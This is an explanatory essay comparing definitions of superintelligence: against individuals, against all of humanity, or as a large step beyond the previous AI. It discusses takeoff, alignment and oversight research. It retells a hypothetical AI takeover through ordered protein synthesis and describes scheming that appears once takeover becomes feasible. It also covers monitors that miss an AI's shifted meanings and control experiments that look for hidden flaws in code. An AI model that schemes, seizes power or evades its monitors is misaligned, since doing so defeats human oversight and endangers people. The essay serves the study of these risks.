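# Defining superintelligence: a large step beyond the previous best AI, or outperforming all of humanity

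## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than humans across most kinds of thinking. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and many arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on it. Writers disagree about how to judge whether an AI is "far more capable". Some compare it with the most capable individual person, and some with humanity as a whole. Others look at how far it surpasses the AI systems people built and tested before it, or at whether it could do a particular thing, such as take over the world.

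Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that comfortably beats the best human specialist in every field, from mathematical proof to drug design. It needs so much hardware that only one copy exists, and it thinks at about human speed, so the world's scientists and engineers together still produce far more new technology than it does. The laboratory studied its predecessor for a year, and that system was almost as good.

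People will call this AI superintelligent if they compare it with individual people, but not if they compare it with all of humanity or require a large step beyond the previous system. They all have the facts about the machine right but disagree about which comparison matters, and that depends on what the word is for. Writers on AI risk use it to mark the point at which people could permanently lose control of their future, so they need the comparison that best marks that point.

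### A machine against a person

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first of the two classic definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

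Good's definition compares the machine with one man at a time, which leaves a gap in the argument because people mostly design machines in teams. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put the number of engineers who work on a new computer chip at about 400. A machine that outdoes each of the 400 would not necessarily outdo all of them working together. Extra copies or extra speed might make up the difference, but Good's definition doesn't require either.

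In that paper, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could run on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

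His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of the book, quotes its definition of a superintelligence as something that "exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. The plural "humans" is looser than "the best human brains", but it still most naturally implies a comparison with individual people. Bostrom made an exception only for collective superintelligence, which he compared with the best existing groups as well as with individuals.

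### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take. One is speed superintelligence, which can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). Bostrom's example is an emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom took such speeds seriously because he estimated that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons (*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group).

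*Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom imagined a "MegaEarth" so populous that 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins would be alive at once, assuming one for every ten billion people. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* counts corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense, because Bostrom kept the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

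Adding people helps only when a task can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. Science may be similar. A commenter below the summary compared four lists of significant advances and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. These are informal forum comments, and nobody there had data that could show whether the decline came from adding scientists or from discoveries getting harder. On either explanation, a million times as many researchers would not produce a million times as much science.

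The third form is quality, and debates about humanity as a comparator rely heavily on it. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a text he posted to a mailing list, had already illustrated the idea by noting that speeding up a dog's brain would give the dog more time to think but would not make its brain human. Qualitative outperformance, then, means doing what the other party could not do even with more time or more people.

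One objection is that quality reduces to speed, because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience could carry out any computation by hand, one step at a time. But a calculation that would outlast both the person and their civilisation is of no use to either. *Superintelligence 5* therefore defines the quality form in terms of tasks that humans cannot do in practice. The border between quality and speed is still blurred, as Bostrom conceded in 1998. He also argued in the book that each form could eventually produce the others, since a very fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one.

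### Words for the argument about catastrophe

A doom model is an explicit account of the steps by which AI leads to human extinction or permanent loss of control. It may or may not give a probability for each step. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates Bostrom's book as a list of numbered premises, which is close to a doom model. The first premise is that a superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future.

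The definition therefore affects how much support each premise needs. If superintelligence means beating the best individual in each field, the opening premise, that such a system will arrive, is comparatively easy to accept, but the later premise, that it could overpower everybody, needs a good deal of support. If superintelligence means beating humanity as a whole, the system's power is easier to believe in and its arrival is harder. Both premises must use the same definition to form a single argument.

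Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. A program built to make money is misaligned in a small way if it learns to do so by falsifying the accounts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Definitions of superintelligence concern ability, so proving that superintelligence is coming would not establish what goals it would have.

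Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Bostrom argued that its pace depends on how much effort goes into improving the AI ("optimization power") and how difficult the AI is to improve further ("recalcitrance"). *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, highlights the crossover in his account, when the AI itself begins to supply much of the effort and each gain starts to speed up the next. Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* presents his argument as fairly as possible but finds it unconvincing.

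People often confuse takeoff with discontinuity, which is a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts. A fast takeoff can happen without one. If an AI's ability, on some agreed scale, doubles every month for a year, it grows about four-thousandfold. That is a fast takeoff by most standards, but each doubling is what the trend predicted. A discontinuity can also occur during a slow takeoff, for example if a single release delivers ten years' ordinary progress overnight and little happens for the next decade. The difference matters to anyone who defines superintelligence by its distance from the previous system, because that distance depends on how much capability changes between one tested system and the next, not only on how much time passes.

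### Comparator, domains and margin

Every definition makes three choices, although its author may make them without noticing.

One thing a definition has to settle is the comparator, which is what the AI has to outperform. Good and Bostrom chose an individual person. The humanity-relative definition uses humanity as a whole, and the gap-relative definition uses the best earlier AI. The effect-based definition has no comparator and instead names a result that the AI must be able to bring about. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an early essay on the problem, takes this approach, defining superintelligence by whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs.

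A definition also has to settle which domains count. Good asked for all intellectual activities, and Bostrom for nearly all. Some later writers ask only for technologically relevant cognition, meaning the research, engineering, planning and strategy that go into developing and using new technology. The choice matters because abilities are uneven, and an AI might lead the world in chemistry but be dull in conversation.

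A definition has to settle the margin, or how much better the AI must be. The classic definitions use only the words "far" and "much". The margin is easy to give as a number for the speed form of superintelligence, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious what multiplying intelligence by ten would mean for the quality form.

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines degrees of superhuman ability. A machine is weakly superhuman in a domain if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. It is strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. Optimal performance is enough because no machine can beat humans by a significant margin at a game like noughts and crosses, which people can already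 play perfectly.

Arbital adds a stricter condition on how the machine acts. Let U stand for what the machine is trying to achieve, and let E[U | π] be the amount of U that plan π is expected to yield. If a human can see that E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁] for two plans π₀ and π₁, then a superintelligence will almost certainly not choose π₀. It may not choose π₁ either, because it may have found a better plan. This condition makes the margin precise without any measure of intelligence. The machine is far enough ahead when people can no longer spot its mistakes. Arbital applies a parallel condition to the machine's estimates, which requires the machine to match every human group as well as every individual. Even a definition that starts from individuals seems to tend towards groups once its author tries to make it exact.

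| Definition | Comparator | Domains | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Any one person | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | No figure |
| Arbital | All humans; for estimates, human groups too | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal performance |
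| *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* | An outcome: outwitting people | Whatever outwitting them takes | Enough to win |

### Four tests for a definition

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI and related terms, argues that one should ask what purpose a definition serves. There is little point in asking which definition of superintelligence is the true one. For legal purposes, the review cites the scholar Jonas Schuett, who wants definitions to be precise, understandable, practicable, flexible, and neither too broad nor too narrow. It warns that such criteria can conflict. A definition meant for reasoning about catastrophe has to meet somewhat different criteria, and four tests cover most of them.

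A definition of superintelligence should include systems that could cause a catastrophe and exclude those that could not. Good's definition excludes some dangerous systems. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* gives the example of a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking. Strictly, it is not ultraintelligent, but it could still conquer the earth. Arbital acknowledges a similar problem with its own definition, since many or most alignment problems ought to appear before full superintelligence does. Legal wording can also miss its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without, strictly, placing them in orbit.

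*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports a proposal that a regulator should be able to tell whether a model meets a definition before the model is released, and ideally before it is developed. This need is more pressing for superintelligence than in most regulation, because a definition that people can apply only after an AI takeover is of no use to them. Mathematical precision does not guarantee that people can check whether a system meets a definition. The researchers Legg and Hutter devised a formal measure of intelligence that would in principle rank any AI against any human, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

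A definition of superintelligence has to settle whether its threshold stays fixed as AI improves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky relay a familiar complaint that an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess, for example, was considered the height of intelligence until the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If the threshold for superintelligence likewise always stays a little beyond the latest system, warnings tied to it will never take effect. Setting a fixed number may not solve this problem. In the 1990s, American export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and ordinary progress in chips forced officials to revise the figure six times within a decade. The level of danger that the threshold marks has to stay fixed, even if the number changes.

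A definition of superintelligence should leave open whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis may be wrong, but the dispute is real and evidence could bear on it. If "superintelligent" already means "able to overpower humanity", then "a superintelligence could overpower humanity" is true by definition, and the disputed assumption is hidden in the claim that someone will build one.

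## Superintelligence as outperforming all of humanity

The humanity-relative definition counts an AI as superintelligent only if it outperforms humanity as a whole. It is appealing because it compares the AI with everyone who would have to stop it if it were hostile. Scientists, governments, companies and laboratories would all respond, using the recorded knowledge of earlier generations. Together, they might out-think an AI that outperforms any individual specialist.

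### The civilization baseline

Bostrom's basic definition compares an AI with individuals, but in his 2014 book he also compares AI with all of humanity. He pictures the ability of the most advanced AI as a curve that rises past a series of horizontal lines. The lowest is the human baseline, which is what a representative adult can do with the information and technology available in a developed country. Further up is the "civilization baseline", where the AI matches the combined intellectual ability of all of humanity. Above that is "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater than humanity's combined ability. Takeoff is the rise from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, although the AI may go on improving afterwards.

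The distinction between outperforming any individual human and outperforming all of humanity matters more if AI improves slowly. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab (2014) describes AIs that first become more intelligent than any human who has ever lived and then overtake human society as a whole, possibly within seconds or hours. At that speed, the choice of definition makes little difference, because an AI that met one would soon meet the other. If the process takes thirty years, people will spend much of their working lives alongside AIs that meet only one definition. *Superintelligence 6* notes that the economist Robin Hanson criticised the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

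The civilization baseline may mark a real change in how an AI project improves. A project much smaller than the rest of the world gets most of its improvements from other people's work. *Superintelligence 6* models a project that starts at a tenth of the size of the world and relies mostly on outside help. It reaches the crossover, where it supplies most of its own improvement, only when it has grown as large as the world. A second project, which supplies all its own inputs, is at the crossover from the start and grows much more abruptly. The model is very simple, but AI developers depend on chip makers, universities and other people's software, so they probably resemble the first project more than the second. Such a developer would match humanity and stop needing its help at about the same time.

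Bostrom fixed his baselines at 2014 levels. That makes takeoff easier to date, but people's abilities change. Suppose an AI matches what humanity could do in 2014, but by then better tools, including other AIs, have made people three times as productive at research. The AI has reached the civilization baseline but does only a third as much research as humanity does at that time.

When Bostrom turns from the timing of takeoff to power, he compares an AI with the rest of the world, so the standard changes as others' abilities change. He lists six strategically important tasks, including hacking, strategizing and technology research, and calls outstanding ability at one of them a "superpower". An AI has the technology research superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined, so only one agent can have it at a time. To see why, let a and b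 be the abilities of two AIs and w the ability of everyone else, and suppose that abilities can be added. The first AI has the superpower only if a > b + w, and the second only if b > a + w. If both had it, adding the two inequalities would give 0 > 2w, which is impossible because w can't be negative.

So if two laboratories build equally strong AIs, neither AI has the superpower, even if each could out-invent all humans combined. The humanity-relative definition counts both as superintelligent because it compares them with people, not with each other. That seems better for a warning about losing control. The two AIs might hold each other in check or strike a bargain, but in either case people would no longer make the decisions.

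### Groups that cannot compete

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they distinguish "superhuman" from superintelligent AI. A "superhuman" AI has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. It may be only slightly better, and the best humans may still do better at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI "vastly outstrips human intelligence", and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain.

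They treat that last point as an assumption and defend it in the book's sixth chapter. Somebody could therefore agree that an AI far exceeds human intelligence and still doubt that it would defeat every government and research institute. The humanity-relative definition rules out that doubt, because an AI counts as superintelligent only if it outperforms such groups. Someone using this definition must instead show that anyone will build such an AI.

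"Real-world groups" are also a different opponent from the combined intellect of humanity, which includes people who have never heard of one another and might refuse to cooperate. An AI could outmatch every actual government and company but still fall short of what eight billion people could do in perfect coordination. That combined ability is hard to measure, and a real conflict would involve the groups that exist. But Yudkowsky and Soares require a much wider margin than Bostrom's civilization baseline, since an AI can reach the baseline by matching humanity, while their definition requires that everyone else be completely unable to compete.

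The book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably. The difference matters in its second part, where the AIs in a takeover story start out only weakly smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote them that way because they think superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing extinction. If they are right, the choice of word matters little. Readers who disagree need to be more careful, since evidence that AI will soon beat the best individuals is easy to mistake for evidence that it will soon beat humanity as a whole.

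Arbital grades ability one domain at a time, and a superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. This definition requires more breadth than one that compares an AI's total ability with humanity's. An AI could far exceed humanity's combined ability in everything that affects power and still not qualify if it wrote poetry only as well as the best poets.

According to Arbital, a superintelligence would still make mistakes, but people couldn't reliably tell in advance which way it would be wrong. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, for example, but nobody should be able to say that it will guess 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would have thought of that too. Arbital compares this with trying to predict, without private information, that Microsoft's share price will rise by 20 per cent in six months.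 The market makes mistakes, but the price already reflects what a great many traders know, so a lone investor rarely knows better. Humanity would be in roughly the same position with a superintelligence.

### Overwhelming superintelligence

In everyday use, "superintelligence" increasingly refers to weaker systems. Some people call an AI superintelligent because it excels at certain coding tasks, even if it loses focus and copes badly with anything unfamiliar. One writer on AI risk responded by coining "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is overwhelmingly more capable than humanity. To keep up with such an AI, people would have to improve by a similar number of orders of magnitude, perhaps by enhancing their own intelligence or by using weaker AIs to watch over the stronger one. Working harder or organising themselves better wouldn't be enough.

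The reasons for the new phrase were practical. Much AI safety research may end up being about moderately superhuman systems, and researchers will want a short name for them. Anyone who reserves "superintelligence" for the extreme case will have to defend that usage in every conversation. A clumsy phrase is more likely to keep its meaning because people won't want to use it casually.

Opponents would rather keep the plain word "superintelligence" with its established meaning. They say that nobody used to call a calculator or Deep Blue superintelligent, and that a field shouldn't give up its terms whenever advertisers misuse them. If weaker systems need a name, they say, somebody can invent one. This is a fair complaint about hype, but it gives little support to the humanity-relative definition, because the established meaning is Bostrom's comparison with individuals. Restoring it would still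 leave no separate word for AIs that outperform all of humanity.

Another criticism is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends partly on how well people secure their computers and monitor what it does, so the same AI could be overwhelming in one world and manageable in another. The writer who coined the phrase replied that people want to avoid being overwhelmed, however it happens. That makes the phrase useful for talking about danger, but less useful for comparing abilities. Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" refers to almost the same level and doesn't depend on anyone's security.

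### Why technology matters most

An AI could take humanity's place without beating it at everything. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He wrote that every invention and scientific theory has had to come from a human mind, and that the supply of human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The Oxford Martin School's description of the book uses the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

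The argument for narrowing the comparison to technologically relevant cognition is that an AI could displace people without ever writing a good poem. Humans gained power over gorillas because they could clear forests, build roads and make guns, not because they were far better at poetry.

Another reason Bostrom looked at particular tasks is that people couldn't tell from an AI's IQ what it could do. A future AI with an IQ of 6,455 might only have a collection of tricks for passing intelligence tests. People would learn much more about what an AI could do to them from whether it can design a better engine or a new weapon.

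Combining these points gives a narrower definition, on which an AI is superintelligent if it outperforms humanity as a whole at technologically relevant cognition. This is a reconstruction from two parts of Bostrom's book, his explanation of human dominance and his technology research superpower, which he measures against the rest of civilisation. But he expected a full superintelligence to excel at all six of his tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the narrower definition when they restrict the comparison to practically important domains. They also expect AI to acquire whatever lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, "build rockets and centrifuges and cities".

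Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, uses the related term PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do essentially all the work people now do to advance science and technology. The narrowed definition instead requires AI to outperform all human researchers together. In practice the difference may be small, because a laboratory that can replace one researcher with software can run as many copies as its hardware allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the possible products of very rapid progress, so a lead in research could become a military lead.

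Bostrom retells one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI takes over mainly through superior technology. The AI learns to design proteins, orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories and finds someone to mix the products when they arrive. The mixture forms very primitive molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery. Bostrom points out that only the first and last steps need more than human ability. Con artists already persuade strangers to follow instructions, and a human came up with the plan. He offers the scenario only as an illustration, and it assumes that such machinery is possible, which nobody has demonstrated. If it is possible, ordinary human cunning and extraordinary engineering skill would be enough for an AI to carry out the plan.

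The gorilla example leaves out persuasion. Humans couldn't have talked gorillas into giving up their forests, but an AI could talk to people. Bostrom's six tasks include social manipulation, and an AI that was better at it than all of humanity might be very dangerous even if it was a mediocre engineer. The narrowed definition would exclude such an AI. A defender of that definition could correctly answer that persuasion only gives an AI the use of tools people already have, whereas research gives it tools that nobody can match, but the existing tools include nuclear weapons.

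It is also unclear how much the narrower definition leaves out. Bostrom thought an AI might be superb at engineering and useless at everything else. But he also thought this might be impossible, since an engineer has to understand what people are asking for, foresee how a design will behave outside the laboratory, deal with faults and get hold of materials. An AI that could do all this better than the whole world would probably be good at many other things too. The definition would then leave out abilities such as poetry and cooking, but few important ones.

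Bostrom explains human dominance by saying that greater intelligence let humans pass on culture more efficiently, so that knowledge built up over generations. *Superintelligence 8* raises a doubt about this explanation. If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, the crucial advance may have been a special talent for storing and communicating information, with general intelligence playing a smaller part. One commenter there argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees in what they could do than to people with modern technology, although their brains were essentially like ours. Another replied that even those people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

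Both commenters could be right. Human brains may have been good enough to start the process, and most of the progress may then have come from accumulating knowledge. AI might well be good at accumulating knowledge too. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly combine their databases, so that each copy knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. A definition based on technology should therefore count the ability to share knowledge and build on it, since an AI could outperform humanity that way even if no single copy were a genius.

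### Chimpanzees and rockets

An AI could outperform humanity simply by doing the same research sooner. But people who compare AI with humanity often mean qualitative outperformance, a gap that more time or more people would not close. The usual illustration is that chimpanzees have made no progress toward building a rocket in millions of years, and ten billion of them still would not build one.

Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above ours as ours is above that of chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins. He argues that computing power, social organization and training don't fully explain the gap between humans and other animals. Some elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and chimpanzees have received intensive training from humans, but neither has acquired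 the full range of human abilities. Many of these abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from specific features of the human brain.

Like chimpanzees, hunter-gatherers didn't build rockets, and one person alone in a forest would get no further than a chimpanzee. Building rockets requires brains that can learn from other people, and knowledge accumulated over a very long time. Having more time and more individuals makes an enormous difference to creatures with such brains but almost none to chimpanzees. This suggests that intelligence has at least one important threshold, with humans above it and chimpanzees below. If there were another threshold higher up, an AI that passed it would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.

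In the 2014 book, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they filled that role by getting there first, not by being ideally suited to it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first such species were also as intelligent as anything could usefully be. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. Their case shows that some abilities depend on specialised circuitry, not just on general brain power. There may be other abilities, perhaps as valuable as language, for which no human has the circuitry.

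*Superintelligence 8* reports Ernest Davis's objection that brains grew far more before humans evolved than in the last step from apes to humans, but the earlier growth brought no comparable increase in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain but doesn't run the world. His objection fits the idea of thresholds quite well, because it implies that a lot of extra intelligence may bring little extra power unless it crosses one. But it doesn't help us judge whether there is another threshold.

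Large groups of people also do well at technology, because much of the work, such as building a space shuttle (one of Bostrom's examples), divides into parts. Groups are much worse at tasks whose parts all depend on each other. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to *In Search of Lost Time*. Humanity is therefore a more formidable competitor in engineering than in literature, which is awkward for a definition that leaves literature out. To outperform humanity qualitatively at technology, an AI would need its advantage in the parts that don't divide easily, such as strategy or the search for a new theory. Bostrom thinks that strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs may be among these parts.

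### Whether people could learn what an AI knows

A common reply to the chimpanzee comparison is that a person with language and writing can in principle learn any explanation, given enough time. An engineer can explain a rocket to a teenager but not to a chimpanzee. If an idea is too big to hold in mind, people can write it down and work through it a piece at a time. On this view, an AI might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not have a thought that they could never understand.

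It is hard for people to be sure of this, because they would feel just as confident if some ideas were beyond human understanding. A notation for whole numbers can express numbers of any size, and it would seem complete to somebody who had never needed a fraction. Human language may have similar gaps. People can extend a language to cover anything they can think of, but they wouldn't notice that it lacked a word for something they couldn't conceive. This doesn't show that such ideas exist.

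People can also work through an idea in pieces without understanding it. Someone who has checked each line of a very long proof may agree that it is correct and still have no idea how to come up with the next proof. Bostrom notes that human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time. Paper gives people more storage, but they can still consider only a few items together. He suggests that an AI with a larger working memory might immediately grasp complicated relationships that people have to work out through slow calculation.

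The more serious weakness of the reply is that it concerns learning explanations, while outperforming humanity is about finding them. Physics students learn general relativity every year, but hardly any of them would have discovered it. A hostile AI would also have no reason to explain its inventions to the people it was using them against, and being able to understand a new weapon after twenty years of lessons would not protect humanity from it.

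Bostrom accepts a version of the claim that nothing is permanently out of reach. He distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something more capable, which he calls its indirect reach. If people can eventually create a superintelligence, everything it can do is within humanity's indirect reach. But people trying to keep control of an AI can't count on building a second one, particularly if they don't know how to make the second one trustworthy.

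The reply limits what "qualitative" can mean. As with the person calculating by hand, what counts is what people could do in the time they realistically have. Suppose an AI takes a year to develop a technology that humanity would reach in three centuries. People could invent it in principle, but during that year they are as helpless as if they couldn't. On this reading, however, the difference between the AI and humanity becomes one of degree. More researchers, better organisation or help from other AIs might cut the three centuries to thirty years, whereas nothing similar would help the chimpanzees.

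## Superintelligence as a large step beyond the previous best system

Under the gap-relative definition, an AI is superintelligent if it exceeds the previous best system by a large margin, regardless of how it compares with people. The size of the margin matters because people dealing with a new AI can use the AIs they already have and what they learned from testing them. Both are likely to be useful if the new system is only slightly better than the last one, and both may fail if it is far better.

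### The definition stated exactly

Number AI systems in the order in which people built them, and let cₙ be the capability of the nth system on some agreed scale. Let bₙ be the highest capability among the systems before it. System n is superintelligent if

cₙ − bₙ > m,

where m is the chosen margin. If the best system so far scores 70 and the margin is 20, a new system qualifies at 91 but not at 89. Humans do not appear in the formula at all.

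Defining superintelligence as a large step beyond the previous best system requires a way to compare the sizes of steps, whereas comparing an AI with humanity only requires knowing which is ahead. Comparing steps takes a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in ability, and there is no agreed scale like this for intelligence. Suppose three successive systems solve 10, 20 and 35 problems on a test. The later step is larger by subtraction (15 against 10), but the earlier one is larger by ratio (2 against 1.75). A required margin of 12 problems would make the third system superintelligent but not the second, while a required ratio of 1.9 would do the reverse.

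The definition must also specify which earlier systems count. A laboratory may train a model and delete it, or use it privately for months. If the comparison is meant to reflect what people have learned, bₙ should be the best system that the people responsible for the new one have studied. This would exclude a rival's secret model, even if it is almost as capable as the new system, because they cannot learn from it.

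Writers rarely, if ever, define "superintelligence" as a large step beyond the previous best system. Good, Bostrom and Arbital all define it by comparison with humans. Writers usually treat the large step as a condition for the danger instead. In her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a radical discontinuity, and Max Harms denied that it does in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Neither proposed changing the meaning of "superintelligence", whereas the gap-relative definition makes the disputed condition part of that meaning.

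### Why the size of the step could matter

All knowledge of how AIs behave comes from existing AIs. Developers find a fault in one model, correct it and hope that the correction will also work on the next. Harms grants that slow progress isn't enough to make this work, because research on aligning current AIs (getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend) also has to be relevant to later ones. A large step between models makes evidence from the earlier one less useful, just as an engineer who has tested a bridge with a 40-tonne load can say a good deal about how it would carry 42 tonnes but not much about 400.

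Safety evidence may also go out of date for more specific reasons. An AI that could not take over the world has little reason to plan a takeover, even if its goals would favour one, so tests on it may find no such plans. Harms suggests that the first AI able to succeed might also be the first to put a lot of effort into scheming, though he regards this as an open question.

Monitoring can also fail if an AI starts using familiar words in a way its overseer cannot follow, even without inventing a secret language. A commenter on his essay imagines an earnest AI supervised by an overseer with no sense of humour. If the AI learns sarcasm, the overseer keeps reading its words literally and misses that their meaning has changed.

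The strongest argument for the gap-relative definition combines testing with supervision. Human abilities change very little from one AI release to the next, so people must get better at checking AIs mostly through help from other AIs. If their best helper is the previous system, that helper is less capable than the new one by exactly cₙ − bₙ. The same quantity measures how far the new system is from the ones people have tested and how far it is ahead of its overseers, while a comparison with humanity measures neither. People might be able to manage an AI far beyond humanity if a well-understood and well-behaved predecessor were almost as good, but they might not be able to manage a less capable AI if nothing remotely like it had existed before.

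But capability is only a rough guide to how much two systems differ. The same commenter points out that an update could scramble an AI's reasoning, and so defeat its monitors, without making it more capable. Another says the changes between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 included training with external tools, a private scratchpad for reasoning and much more AI-generated training data. Any of these could change how a model behaves, and a single capability score would not show which of them had.

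The argument about hidden plans also supports the definition less than it seems to. If an AI starts to scheme when scheming becomes worthwhile, the change comes at a particular level of ability. The size of the step from the previous best system doesn't determine whether a new AI reaches that level.

### The strongest AI that people trust

The previous best system may be a poor overseer because it could be misaligned itself and might help the new system hide something. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), in *AI Control*, studied what developers could do about this. They treated GPT-4 as a model that might be trying to slip hidden flaws into code, and used the weaker GPT-3.5 to look for them. They trusted GPT-3.5 because they thought it was too weak to scheme effectively.

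Supervision therefore depends on the gap cₙ − tₙ, where tₙ is the capability of the strongest AI that people trust to supervise system n. If that AI is one of the earlier systems, tₙ can't be higher than bₙ, so the gap is at least as large as the step from the previous best system. The gap can grow much larger than the step if each release is slightly better than the last but people don't trust any of the new releases to supervise.

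Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiments on this kind of distance. People can't yet test how well they would supervise an AI far more capable than themselves, so the researchers had a small model supervise a large one. They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered:

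PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance).

If the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the large one gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers but 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 15/30, or one half. A PGR of 0 means that the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

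When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training recovered about half of the gap. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. But plain training typically recovered only about 10 per cent when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what developers do when they try to align a chatbot.

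The effect of a wider gap between supervisor and student varied by task. Larger students tended to recover a larger share of the performance gap on the language tasks, but on chess puzzles they recovered a smaller share under the same supervisor. Small steps worked better, at least in chess, where the researchers got better results by having the small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still.

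PGR can also make a wide gap look safer than it is, because it is a fraction. Recovering 80 per cent of a 40-point gap leaves the student 8 points short of its ceiling, while recovering half of a 10-point gap leaves it only 5 points short. Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up differed from the real problem in ways that might make the results look too good. A future AI may be far better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a small model. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out what it had already learned.

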